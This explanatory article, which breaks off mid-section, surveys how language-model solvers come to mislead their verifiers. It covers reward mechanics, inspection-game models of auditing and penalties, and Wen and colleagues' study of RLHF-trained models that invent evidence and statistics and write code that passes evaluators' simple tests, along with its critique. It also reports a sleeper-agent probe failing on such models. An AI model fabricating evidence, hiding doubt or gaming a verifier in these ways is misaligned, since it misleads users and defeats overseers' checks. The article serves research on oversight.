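# How a language-model solver can mislead its verifier: persuasive wrong answers, hidden uncertainty and shortcuts

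## Solvers, verifiers and three ways to mislead

Many systems built on large language models divide a task into answering and checking. A language model, called the *solver*, produces an answer, such as a number, a summary of a court case or a computer program. A *verifier*, which can be a person, a second model or an ordinary program, then decides whether to accept it. Developers pair the two because a solver can easily produce many candidate answers, and spotting a good answer often takes less work than producing one.

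Training can also use the verdict to reward the solver for answers that the verifier accepts. This strengthens whatever gets answers accepted, which is not always good work. An accepted answer may be convincing but wrong, it may leave out doubt that the solver's own behaviour shows, or it may come from a cue or shortcut instead of the reasoning that the task calls for.

### Kinds of verifier

Human verifiers usually have limited time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and ten minutes to judge a program. The evaluators could run the program on their own tests, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

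Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often replace them with a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to predict the score a person would give. An *LLM judge* is a language model that receives the problem and the answer and returns a verdict, often using a list of criteria called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge for medical, legal and financial tasks. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that earns 6 of 10 possible points but also meets a criterion worth −2 therefore scores 0.4.

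Other verifiers are mechanical. A *test suite* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A checker with an *answer key* extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. Mechanical checkers can also be wrong. For example, one that matches strings may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

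### How acceptance becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the solver produces sample answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) bases the reward on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. A newer method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), replaces the reward model with an answer key or a test suite and typically gives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.

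GRPO, an algorithm common in RLVR, turns the verifier's verdicts into training scores. The solver answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer scores about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still scores about +1.73, because the scores depend only on the verifier's verdicts.

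So acceptance has to stay separate from *ground truth*, which is whether the answer is correct. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A *false alarm* is correct work that a check flags as faulty. The literature uses "false positive" for both. Gupta and Joshi use it for an incorrect response that earns a reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a correct answer flagged by an *auditor*, a verifier that chooses whether to inspect or flag and has its own rewards and costs.

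The false-acceptance rate matters even when the verifier's verdicts aren't used for training. One common use of a verifier is to keep sampling answers until it accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, point out that with unlimited tries the accuracy of this procedure approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They call the difference between that precision and the solver's unaided accuracy the verifier gain. If a solver is right 40% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 36 right and 12 wrong, for a precision of 75% and a gain of 35 points. If the wrong answers become more convincing and the verifier accepts 60% of them, it accepts 36 right and 36 wrong. Precision drops to 50% and the gain to 10 points, even though the solver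 is still right 40% of the time.

In training, a rising score can hide the same confusion. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, split the probability of acceptance into the probability of a correct answer and the probability of an accepted error, and note that the training objective depends only on their sum. A solver that moves from 50% correct answers and 10% accepted errors to 45% and 25% raises its reward from 0.60 to 0.70, even though it gives fewer correct answers. They also prove that, for a fixed verifier that never rejects correct work, the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients in the training record would follow the same distribution whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires information about correctness from outside that record.

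That information is often hard to get. Plesner and colleagues call a verifier that is always right an unattainable oracle, which human annotators and strong models only approximate. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities in RLHF: whether the answer is correct, whether a hurried person approves it, and the reward given by an automatic stand-in for that person, which is the only one used in training.

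### Three questions about an answer

Agarwal and colleagues give three examples of misbehaviour by a solver: a persuasive but incorrect answer, overconfidence, and shortcuts. Each fails a different question.

A wrong answer becomes misleading, or a *persuasive wrong answer*, when its form or argument makes the verifier more likely to accept it. Researchers sometimes deliberately create pressure to persuade. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for example, one network argues for a given answer whether or not it is correct.

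*Hidden uncertainty* is doubt that shows up in the solver's own evidence but is missing from its answer. That evidence can be how much the solver's answers vary across repeated attempts at the problem, the model's internal state, or its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes while working towards a final answer. Hidden uncertainty differs from poor *calibration*, which is a mismatch between stated confidence and how often the answers given with that confidence are right. If a hundred attempts all end in the same wrong number, a confident tone is badly calibrated but hides no doubt.

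*Does the reasoning establish the answer?* A *shortcut* bypasses the reasoning that the task should exercise. One question Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ask in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is whether the reasoning supports the answer independently or merely shows that a candidate fits some of the constraints. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a more mechanical test for shortcuts that depend on a hint. It counts a trace as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes with the hint present and fails once the hint is removed. No reasoning can establish a wrong answer, so for wrong answers the question is only whether the solver attempted the required reasoning or bypassed it. Gupta and Joshi remark that whether accepting a right answer reached by a bad method counts as a verifier's error depends on what the designer wants to reward.

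### One problem, eight replies

One example task is to find the smallest positive integer that is divisible by 7 and leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

If a number leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of 2 to 6, then the number minus 1 is a multiple of all five, and so a multiple of 60, the smallest number they all divide. The candidates are therefore 1, 61, 121, 181, 241, 301 and so on, which have the form 60k + 1. Their remainders when divided by 7 are 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 and 0, so the smallest candidate divisible by 7 is 301, where k = 5.

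The answer 721 is wrong but persuasive. It equals 60 × 12 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1 in all five divisions, and it equals 7 × 103, so it is divisible by 7. A solver can list these six checks, and a reader who repeats them will find no error. The answer is wrong only because a smaller number also passes all six. Anyone who divided 300 by 2 would see that 300 is wrong, because it leaves no remainder.

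A solver hides its uncertainty if it replies only "301" when just 55 of every 100 attempts end in 301 and the rest give various other numbers. Judged by its behaviour, the solver is about 55% sure, but its reply looks exactly like one from a solver that reaches 301 every time.

In the shortcut case, the task appears in a multiple-choice test where the third option happens to be right nine times in ten. The solver picks the third option, 301, for that reason. It could say it is "90% sure" and be well calibrated on that test. But its reply contains no evidence that it can do the arithmetic, and shuffling the options would expose the shortcut.

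The three faults can occur in any combination. In the table, "steady" means that nearly every attempt gives the same answer, and "split" means that only about half do. Every reply sounds certain, and every reply that gives 721 as the answer shows its six correct checks.

| Reply | Persuasive wrong answer | Hidden uncertainty | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 by the derivation, steady | no | no | no |
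| 721 after a slip in dividing 301 by 7, steady | yes | no | no |
| 301 by the derivation, split | no | yes | no |
| 301 as the usual third option, steady | no | no | yes |
| 721 after the same slip, split | yes | yes | no |
| 721 by trying multiples of 7 at random, steady | yes | no | yes |
| 301 as the usual third option, split | no | yes | yes |
| 721 by trying multiples of 7 at random, split | yes | yes | yes |

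An answer key that holds 301 rejects the four replies of 721 and accepts the other four, three of which are faulty. A program that runs only the six divisibility tests accepts all eight. Adding a search through the twelve smaller numbers of the form 60k + 1 would make it reject 721, but it still wouldn't detect doubt or shortcuts, since both can accompany a correct answer. To detect those, a verifier needs repeated attempts, the reasoning trace, a reshuffled test, or access to the model's internal state.

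### Incentives, mistakes and lies

"Misbehaviour" and "incentive" are used here without implying conscious intent, although both words suggest a motive when applied to people. Agarwal and colleagues count a solver as incentivised towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises that behaviour's probability, which does not require the model to reason about rewards. Misbehaviour in this sense is a tendency that training makes more likely. When Wen and colleagues call the misleading they study "unintended", they mean that the developers did not intend it.

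On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar tells another person something the liar believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to models. It treats the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as the model's belief, and counts a lie when the model contradicts that answer under pressure in a setting built around misleading someone. A solver that steadily gives 301 when asked neutrally and 721 when a prompt makes 721 advantageous would be a candidate. The flat "301" would not count because the benchmark excludes omissions, and the lucky third option would not count because it is a true statement. "Mislead" is the better word for all three faults, because many philosophers use it for causing false beliefs with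 or without intent.

An honest mistake is a wrong answer that agrees with what the solver's own evidence supports, such as 721 after a slip that recurs on every attempt. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) offers a behavioural sign of such good faith, which is that the model's responses vary little in meaning when it is sampled many times in the same context. But one reply of 721 is not enough to tell whether training for acceptance influenced it. Investigating that means comparing how often such answers occur in models before and after the training.

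Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical London trials and, apart from a small bonus for correct format, rewarded them only for shifting the belief of a model that played the juror. Against a sceptical juror, invented evidence rose from about one claim per game to more than six. When the researchers asked the models whether the invented claims were true, the models accepted some as real evidence, even outside the courtroom role, and they became worse at recognising inventions as training went on. So the reward had favoured fabrication, some of which was, by the best available test, not deliberate. Extra training that made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications barely changed how many misaligned strategies they used.

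Even the claim about incentives is uncertain. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants. Across 900 questions, asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in the assistant versions but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Training that rewarded answers that look well sourced could explain this, but so could the models simply following the request. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, because nobody varied the reward during training.

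## Why misleading the verifier can pay

If training favours misleading answers, a developer can respond by checking more answers or by punishing bad ones more heavily. Economists and political scientists have studied the same choice in policing and arms control since the 1960s, and Agarwal and colleagues apply models from that work to a solver and an auditor. Counterintuitively, under the model's assumptions, a heavier punishment does not change the solver's behaviour but reduces the auditing.

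### From crime to inspection

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published 1968) treats offending as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If a theft brings in 5 and a conviction costs 25, theft pays whenever the chance of conviction is below 20%. The state can deter theft by raising either the chance or the cost. Raising the fine is cheaper than policing, and Spengler sums up Becker's result as a maximum penalty combined with minimum effort at detection.

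This calculation treats the chance of conviction as fixed. But police officers and tax inspectors have their own incentives, and may put in less effort when there is little to find. An *inspection game* models the choices of both sides. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes it as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps to a legal obligation that the party may have an interest in violating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the disarmament problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

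### The solver-auditor game

In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the solver behaves on a given prompt with probability p_align and otherwise misbehaves. The auditor audits the answer with probability p_audit and otherwise lets it pass. In the simplest form, an audit always reveals the truth. The payoffs are set by six numbers, which have made-up values here for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
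|---|---|---|
| r_A | the solver's reward when an audit clears its answer, or when no audit takes place | 1 |
| r_M | the solver's punishment when an audit exposes misbehaviour | −1 |
| Ω | the solver's extra gain from misbehaving, with or without an audit | 0.5 |
| r_catch | the auditor's reward for exposing misbehaviour | 1 |
| r_fp | the auditor's cost for a false alarm, meaning an audit of a good answer | 1 |
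| r_audit | the auditor's cost for any audit | 0.2 |

An auditor that lets an answer pass earns 0, even if the answer was bad.

Ω stands for the temptation. It could be the extra approval a wrong answer gets for being presented convincingly, or the effort saved by a shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues motivate Ω with RLHF, which they say pushes models to give plausible but incorrect responses when they should abstain.

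A solver that behaves always earns r_A. A solver that misbehaves earns Ω, plus r_M if an audit follows and r_A if none does, which averages out at r_A + Ω − p_audit × (r_A − r_M). The advantage of behaving is the difference between the two, which the paper calls the deterrence margin:

deterrence margin = p_audit × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

When the margin is positive, training pushes the solver towards behaving well. In the example, the penalty gap, r_A − r_M, is 2. Auditing 10% of answers gives a margin of −0.3, so the solver gets more reward by misbehaving. Auditing 40% gives a margin of +0.3, and the break-even rate, where the margin is zero, is 25%.

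The auditor has a margin too. Each audit costs r_audit, earns r_catch if the solver misbehaved and loses r_fp if it behaved:

audit margin = r_catch − r_audit − p_align × (r_catch + r_fp)

With the example values, this is 0.8 − 2 × p_align. The auditor gains 0.8 per audit if the solver never behaves, loses 1.2 if it always behaves, and breaks even if it behaves 40% of the time.

No pair of fixed choices is stable with these payoffs. If the auditor never audits, the solver gains by misbehaving. Once the solver misbehaves, auditing pays. Constant auditing then makes behaving the better choice, and once the solver behaves, auditing brings only costs. The one resting point is a *mixed equilibrium*, a pair of probabilities at which neither side can gain by changing its own. Both margins are zero there, which gives

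p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

In the example, the auditor checks 25% of answers and the solver behaves 40% of the time. The formulas hold only if Ω lies between zero and the penalty gap, and the auditor gains more from a catch than it loses by auditing. If Ω is larger than the gap, even certain detection doesn't deter the solver. If the auditor loses more by auditing than it gains from a catch, it never checks anything.

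### The paradox of penalties

In the formulas, the solver's payoffs affect only the audit rate, and the auditor's payoffs affect only the solver's behaviour.

| Change from the example | Answers audited | Solver behaves | Bad answers that escape audit, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| penalty gap doubled, from 2 to 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 52.5% |
| temptation Ω doubled, from 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
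| catch reward raised from 1 to 3 | 25% | 70% | 22.5% |
| false-alarm cost cut from 1 to 0 | 25% | 80% | 15% |

When the penalty gap doubles, the auditor checks half as often and the solver still behaves well 40% of the time. This is worse for the user, because more bad answers go unchecked. When the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer is raised, the solver behaves well 70% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues present this "paradox of penalties" as an established result, citing Tsebelis (1989), *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, which uses speeding as an example. Drivers can treat the chance of rain as fixed because it doesn't depend on what they do, but police patrols depend on how many people speed. Tsebelis calls it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat a rational opponent like the weather. When fines rise, drivers slow down, so the police find less to catch and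 cut their patrols. Drivers then speed up again until patrolling is just worthwhile for the police, a point that depends only on what the police gain and lose by patrolling.

Tsebelis shows that rewarding good conduct also leaves violations unchanged and reduces enforcement. A higher r_A has the same effect in the solver-auditor game because it widens the penalty gap. Reducing violations requires changing the monitor's payoffs, and Tsebelis (1990) repeats this conclusion as his main policy advice in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

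### Does the paradox hold?

Tsebelis had only indirect evidence, citing a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found the data too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding fits the theory, but it would also fit if penalties did deter crime and the studies of the time could not isolate the effect. Results from later field studies are mixed.

Laboratory experiments are more informative, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran an inspection game with 196 people in Leipzig, who first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another. The other half could pay 5 points to inspect one of these potential thieves and earn 10 if they found a theft. A theft brought in 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds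 and 25 in the rest. These payoffs match the solver-auditor game with a false-alarm cost of zero. The formulas predict that the theft rate will be 50% under both fines and that the inspection rate will fall from 83% to 20% when the fine goes up.

Inspectors checked less often under the higher fine, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts, and theft fell too. In the groups that started with the low fine, theft rates were mostly between 54% and 66% under that fine and between 33% and 46% under the high one. Inspection rates fell from about 48–56% to 31–40%. Groups that started with the high fine showed the same pattern. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) also reports on 196 participants, probably the same people, and adds that they learned only slowly.

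The theory's advice to reward inspectors more did somewhat better. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) gave inspectors larger rewards in a game with 200 participants. Theft fell, as the equilibrium predicts, but inspections also rose, where the equilibrium predicts no change. People in these experiments respond both to the other side's incentives, as game theory assumes, and to their own, as Becker assumed.

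Theorists disagree largely over whether the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that the paradox fails when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had argued that the order of moves makes no difference, because police who deter all speeding will want to cut their patrols. His argument holds only if the police can abandon the rate they chose.

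A developer can often commit to an audit rate, for instance by having a program select answers for audit at random. If the developer fixes the rate at 26%, the deterrence margin is +0.02, and the solver's best response is to behave every time instead of 40% of the time. Larger penalties also deter misbehavior again, as Becker concluded. At a fixed audit rate of 20%, raising the penalty gap from 2 to 4 raises the margin from −0.1 to +0.3. *Audit Games* (2013) builds on this idea for cases such as a hospital that audits its employees' access to health records. The hospital commits to a strategy that the employees may know, and it does better than in any equilibrium without commitment.

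However, the outcome depends on who commits to the audit rate. With the example payoffs, an auditor that fixed its own rate at 26% would face a solver that never misbehaved and would lose about 0.31 per answer. At 24%, the solver would always misbehave and the auditor would earn about 0.19. An auditor that profits from catches and loses nothing for misses does best when the solver misbehaves often. Andreozzi (2004) similarly warns in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* that larger rewards for inspectors can increase the number of violations.

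Other critics question the set-up of the game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco wanted a repeated game and Ordeshook wanted more than two players, while Tsebelis defended his analysis. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies of crime and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) applied evolutionary game theory to the problem. The paradox is therefore sound for one equilibrium of one game, but it is a poor guide to what a given penalty will do in practice. Its more lasting lesson is that a penalty's effect depends on whether the checking continues once the solver looks reliable.

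### When the audit can be wrong

Many tasks have no audit that always reveals the truth. The verdict may come from a debate between models, an LLM judge or a person in a hurry. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues describe such a verdict by its *catch rate*, the share of bad answers that it condemns, and its false-alarm rate, the share of good answers that it condemns. A solver that behaves now also risks the punishment, and the deterrence margin shrinks to

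p_audit × (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

With a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, the break-even audit rate rises from 25% to 0.5 / (0.6 × 2), or about 42%. If the two rates differ by only 0.2, the break-even rate is 125%, so even checking every answer doesn't deter the solver. A larger penalty does help in this case, since raising the gap from 2 to 4 lowers the break-even rate to 62.5% and makes deterrence possible again. This agrees with Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's further point that, even with simultaneous moves, the paradox covers only sufficiently small changes in payoffs.

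The solver's mistakes further weaken its incentive to behave. Let ε be the chance that a solver trying to behave produces a bad answer, and also the chance that a misbehaving one produces a good answer by luck. The first term of the margin is then multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the break-even audit rate in the 0.8 and 0.2 example rises from 42% to 52%.

Noise also changes the auditor's incentives. The developer can't tell which condemnations are correct, so in this version the auditor earns its reward for every condemnation, right or wrong, and incurs the false-alarm cost whenever the verdict clears the answer. With the earlier payoffs and no slips by the solver, good behaviour drops from 40% to 33%. A catch reward of 3 lifts it to 83%. Above a catch reward of 5, the auditor profits even from checking a solver that always behaves, because the verdict condemns one good answer in five. In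 equilibrium, the solver then always behaves and the auditor checks every answer, so the developer pays for every audit and the solver is punished for a fifth of its good answers.

Related work on auditing has not fully addressed this problem. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for other settings but leaves noisy or partial verification for future work.

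### What an audit can punish

The gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate depends on the fault as well as the verifier. Persuasion narrows this gap by lowering the catch rate. If a verifier rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the break-even audit rate with the example payoffs is about 36%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and the verifier rejects only 40% of them, the break-even rate rises to 83%. A solver that learns to persuade therefore gains from misbehaving at audit rates that used to deter it.

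By contrast, a solver cannot easily mislead an answer key with a persuasive wrong answer, but a right answer reached by a shortcut always goes unpunished. If misbehaving means taking a shortcut that always finds the right answer, no solver is condemned, both rates are zero, and the deterrence margin is −Ω at every audit rate and every penalty. Any saving in effort then makes the shortcut worth taking.

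Most shortcuts sometimes fail, but checking answers against a key may still not deter the solver from using them. In the earlier multiple-choice example, the third option was right nine times in ten. Suppose an honest derivation by the same solver is right only eight times in ten. Then 10% of the shortcut answers and 20% of the honest ones fail the check. The difference between the rates is now −0.1, so each additional audit pushes the solver further towards the shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the verdict goes against misbehaviour more often than good behaviour. That assumption holds when an answer key is used to catch wrong answers, but it can fail when the key is used to catch bad methods.

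The key is just as blind to hidden uncertainty, and an admission of doubt earns nothing under the many scoring rules that reward guessing.

### How far the model reaches

The solver and auditor are in conflict only if Ω is positive. If it is zero, the solver can behave without any auditing. Agarwal and colleagues assume that Ω is positive but don't measure it. They also let it vary by prompt and over training, so a single value such as 0.5 is a simplification. The courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues is some evidence for a positive Ω in one setting, while Naboulsi's study of invented citations doesn't settle the question. A developer who sets the audit rate by the formula needs an estimate of Ω for their task, because an underestimate can make the rate too low. If the true value is 1 instead of 0.5, auditing 26% of answers no longer deters the solver.

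The model's auditor also chooses which answers to check without reading them, so it checks good and bad answers at the same rate. A useful auditor reads the answers first and flags the suspicious ones, which is why the random-review scheme in the same paper needs its own analysis.

Even with the right payoffs, training may never settle at the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues note that the models' weights may not be able to produce it, and that it is not in general a stable attractor, so a solver and auditor that start nearby need not move towards it. To see why in the example, suppose both probabilities rise or fall in proportion to their margins, and start with the solver behaving 40% of the time and the auditor checking 35% of answers, ten points above its equilibrium rate. The extra auditing makes the solver behave more, until auditing is no longer worthwhile. The auditor then checks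 less, the solver misbehaves more, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. The two rates circle the equilibrium, with good behaviour swinging between 30% and 50% and the audit rate between 15% and 35%. If both sides update at once in steps of a fixed size, the circle slowly widens. Rauhut and Junker saw similar swings in simulations of agents that responded perfectly to their average experience. The agents matched the equilibrium only on average, and a little randomness in their decisions made the swings much smaller.

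Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the instability that a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold the solver and auditor near a point that is not an equilibrium, such as one where the solver behaves well with hardly any auditing. This could work because language models change gradually under training. With one fixed set of rewards in their coding experiment, the auditor ended up almost never raising a flag, which is the kind of failure the theory suggests.

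With gradual change, the paradox of penalties sets in only after the auditor has adapted. Immediately after the penalty gap doubles, the auditor still checks 25% of answers, so the deterrence margin jumps from 0 to +0.5 and the solver's behaviour improves. The improvement can last if the verifier doesn't learn, because it then never lowers its audit rate. The reward model in ordinary RLHF is usually such a verifier, and it scores every answer, so its audit rate is effectively 100%. The solver then gains by misleading it only if Ω exceeds the penalty gap multiplied by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. With the example payoffs, this happens when that difference is below 0.25.

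## Wrong answers that convince people

In a 2025 study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong answers and whether training makes this worse. They call a solver's growing ability to convince people of wrong answers "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. Other researchers later found faults in the reading half of the experiment that change what it shows about ordinary RLHF.

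### Training for approval

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The solver had to pick one and argue for it. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had decided which option was correct. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

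The solvers were two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers trained each one first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models. They trained a task-specific one on people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, a rule meant to imitate the simple tests from the pilot study. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between ground truth and the evaluators' verdicts.

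People then judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing whether the model had written an answer before or after the reinforcement learning. The 35 reading evaluators were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had the passage in front of them. The ten programming evaluators were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Both groups worked under the time limits given earlier and earned more money for correct verdicts.

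| Set-up | Change in share of answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the solver got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. Evaluators did worse than random guessing after the solver was trained with the task-specific reward.

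Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so these averages do not just reflect a few gullible people. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so their effort had not dropped. However, the programming result rests on only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just under the usual threshold.

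Wen and colleagues also rewarded solvers for matching ground truth and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. So reinforcement learning makes wrong answers this convincing only if the reward allows wrong answers to score well.

### How the wrong answers got through

The reading solver invented evidence even before the reinforcement learning, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, whereas afterwards it fitted the argument. In one case the solver defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. In other cases it quoted real sentences from the passage that happened to favour the wrong option, which is harder to catch because the quotation is accurate. The arguments also became more consistent. The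 earlier solver sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. The later solver defended the same option throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before the training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five tests evaluators tried. One of these passed four evaluator-written tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. A program with that pass rate would pass four tests drawn independently from the benchmark about 0.5% of the time. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, but it suggests the evaluators' tests were too easy, not just too few.

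The programs became harder to read as well, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. The programs also had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

An automatic detector did not help. Earlier researchers had built a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They used it to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. The probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one (50% is guessing). A modified version did no better than chance on the solvers trained with RLHF. This may be because a sleeper agent has learned to respond to a specific trigger, while a solver that has only learned to sound right may have no internal sign that a particular answer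 is wrong.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog track, originally set out to build on this work. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, and reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained solver's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others.

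Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the training code, which cut each story to roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the usual length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and cut versions, and it classified 88.6% of the cut stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the solver's argument, but no part of the story.

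The original paper does not explain either restriction. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the solver's inputs, and the solver did receive part of it. A reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required a solver that could take longer inputs, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the solver reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

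Chandna and colleagues' summary attributes the reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the intended task) entirely to the missing story, but one of their own results contradicts this. When they kept the new solver and the new instructions but removed the story again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The new solver or the new instructions were therefore enough to remove the pattern, and the team did not have the computing budget to find out which.

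They also tested only one of the three set-ups, and they did not repeat the human study. The missing human study matters because a solver can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Wen and colleagues' main finding is that people accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed flat. The repaired solver still gets 28% of answers wrong, and nobody has measured whether those answers would mislead people.

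The programming result is less open to doubt. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied on the forum LessWrong's version of the post that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, since they wanted to study flawed supervision, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the solver to deceive people. They add that popular training software commonly cuts inputs, and that a reward model that can't see the story represents people who have no time to check a long document. They regard intention as a spectrum but still call the result unintended.

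The reply is fair about intention but less convincing about realism. Evaluators with three minutes and the whole passage can look up at least a quotation or two, whereas the reward model could not look up any. The reply also appeals to earlier debate experiments in which the judges had no access to the full text, but those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reading figures show how persuasive a solver can become when its training contains almost no information about the truth, but they are a poor estimate of what RLHF does when that information is available.

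### What training can improve

The dispute helps to show when training favours persuasion. If a solver is right with probability a, the share of its answers that the verifier accepts is

acceptance = a × P(accept a right answer) + (1 − a) × P(accept a wrong answer)

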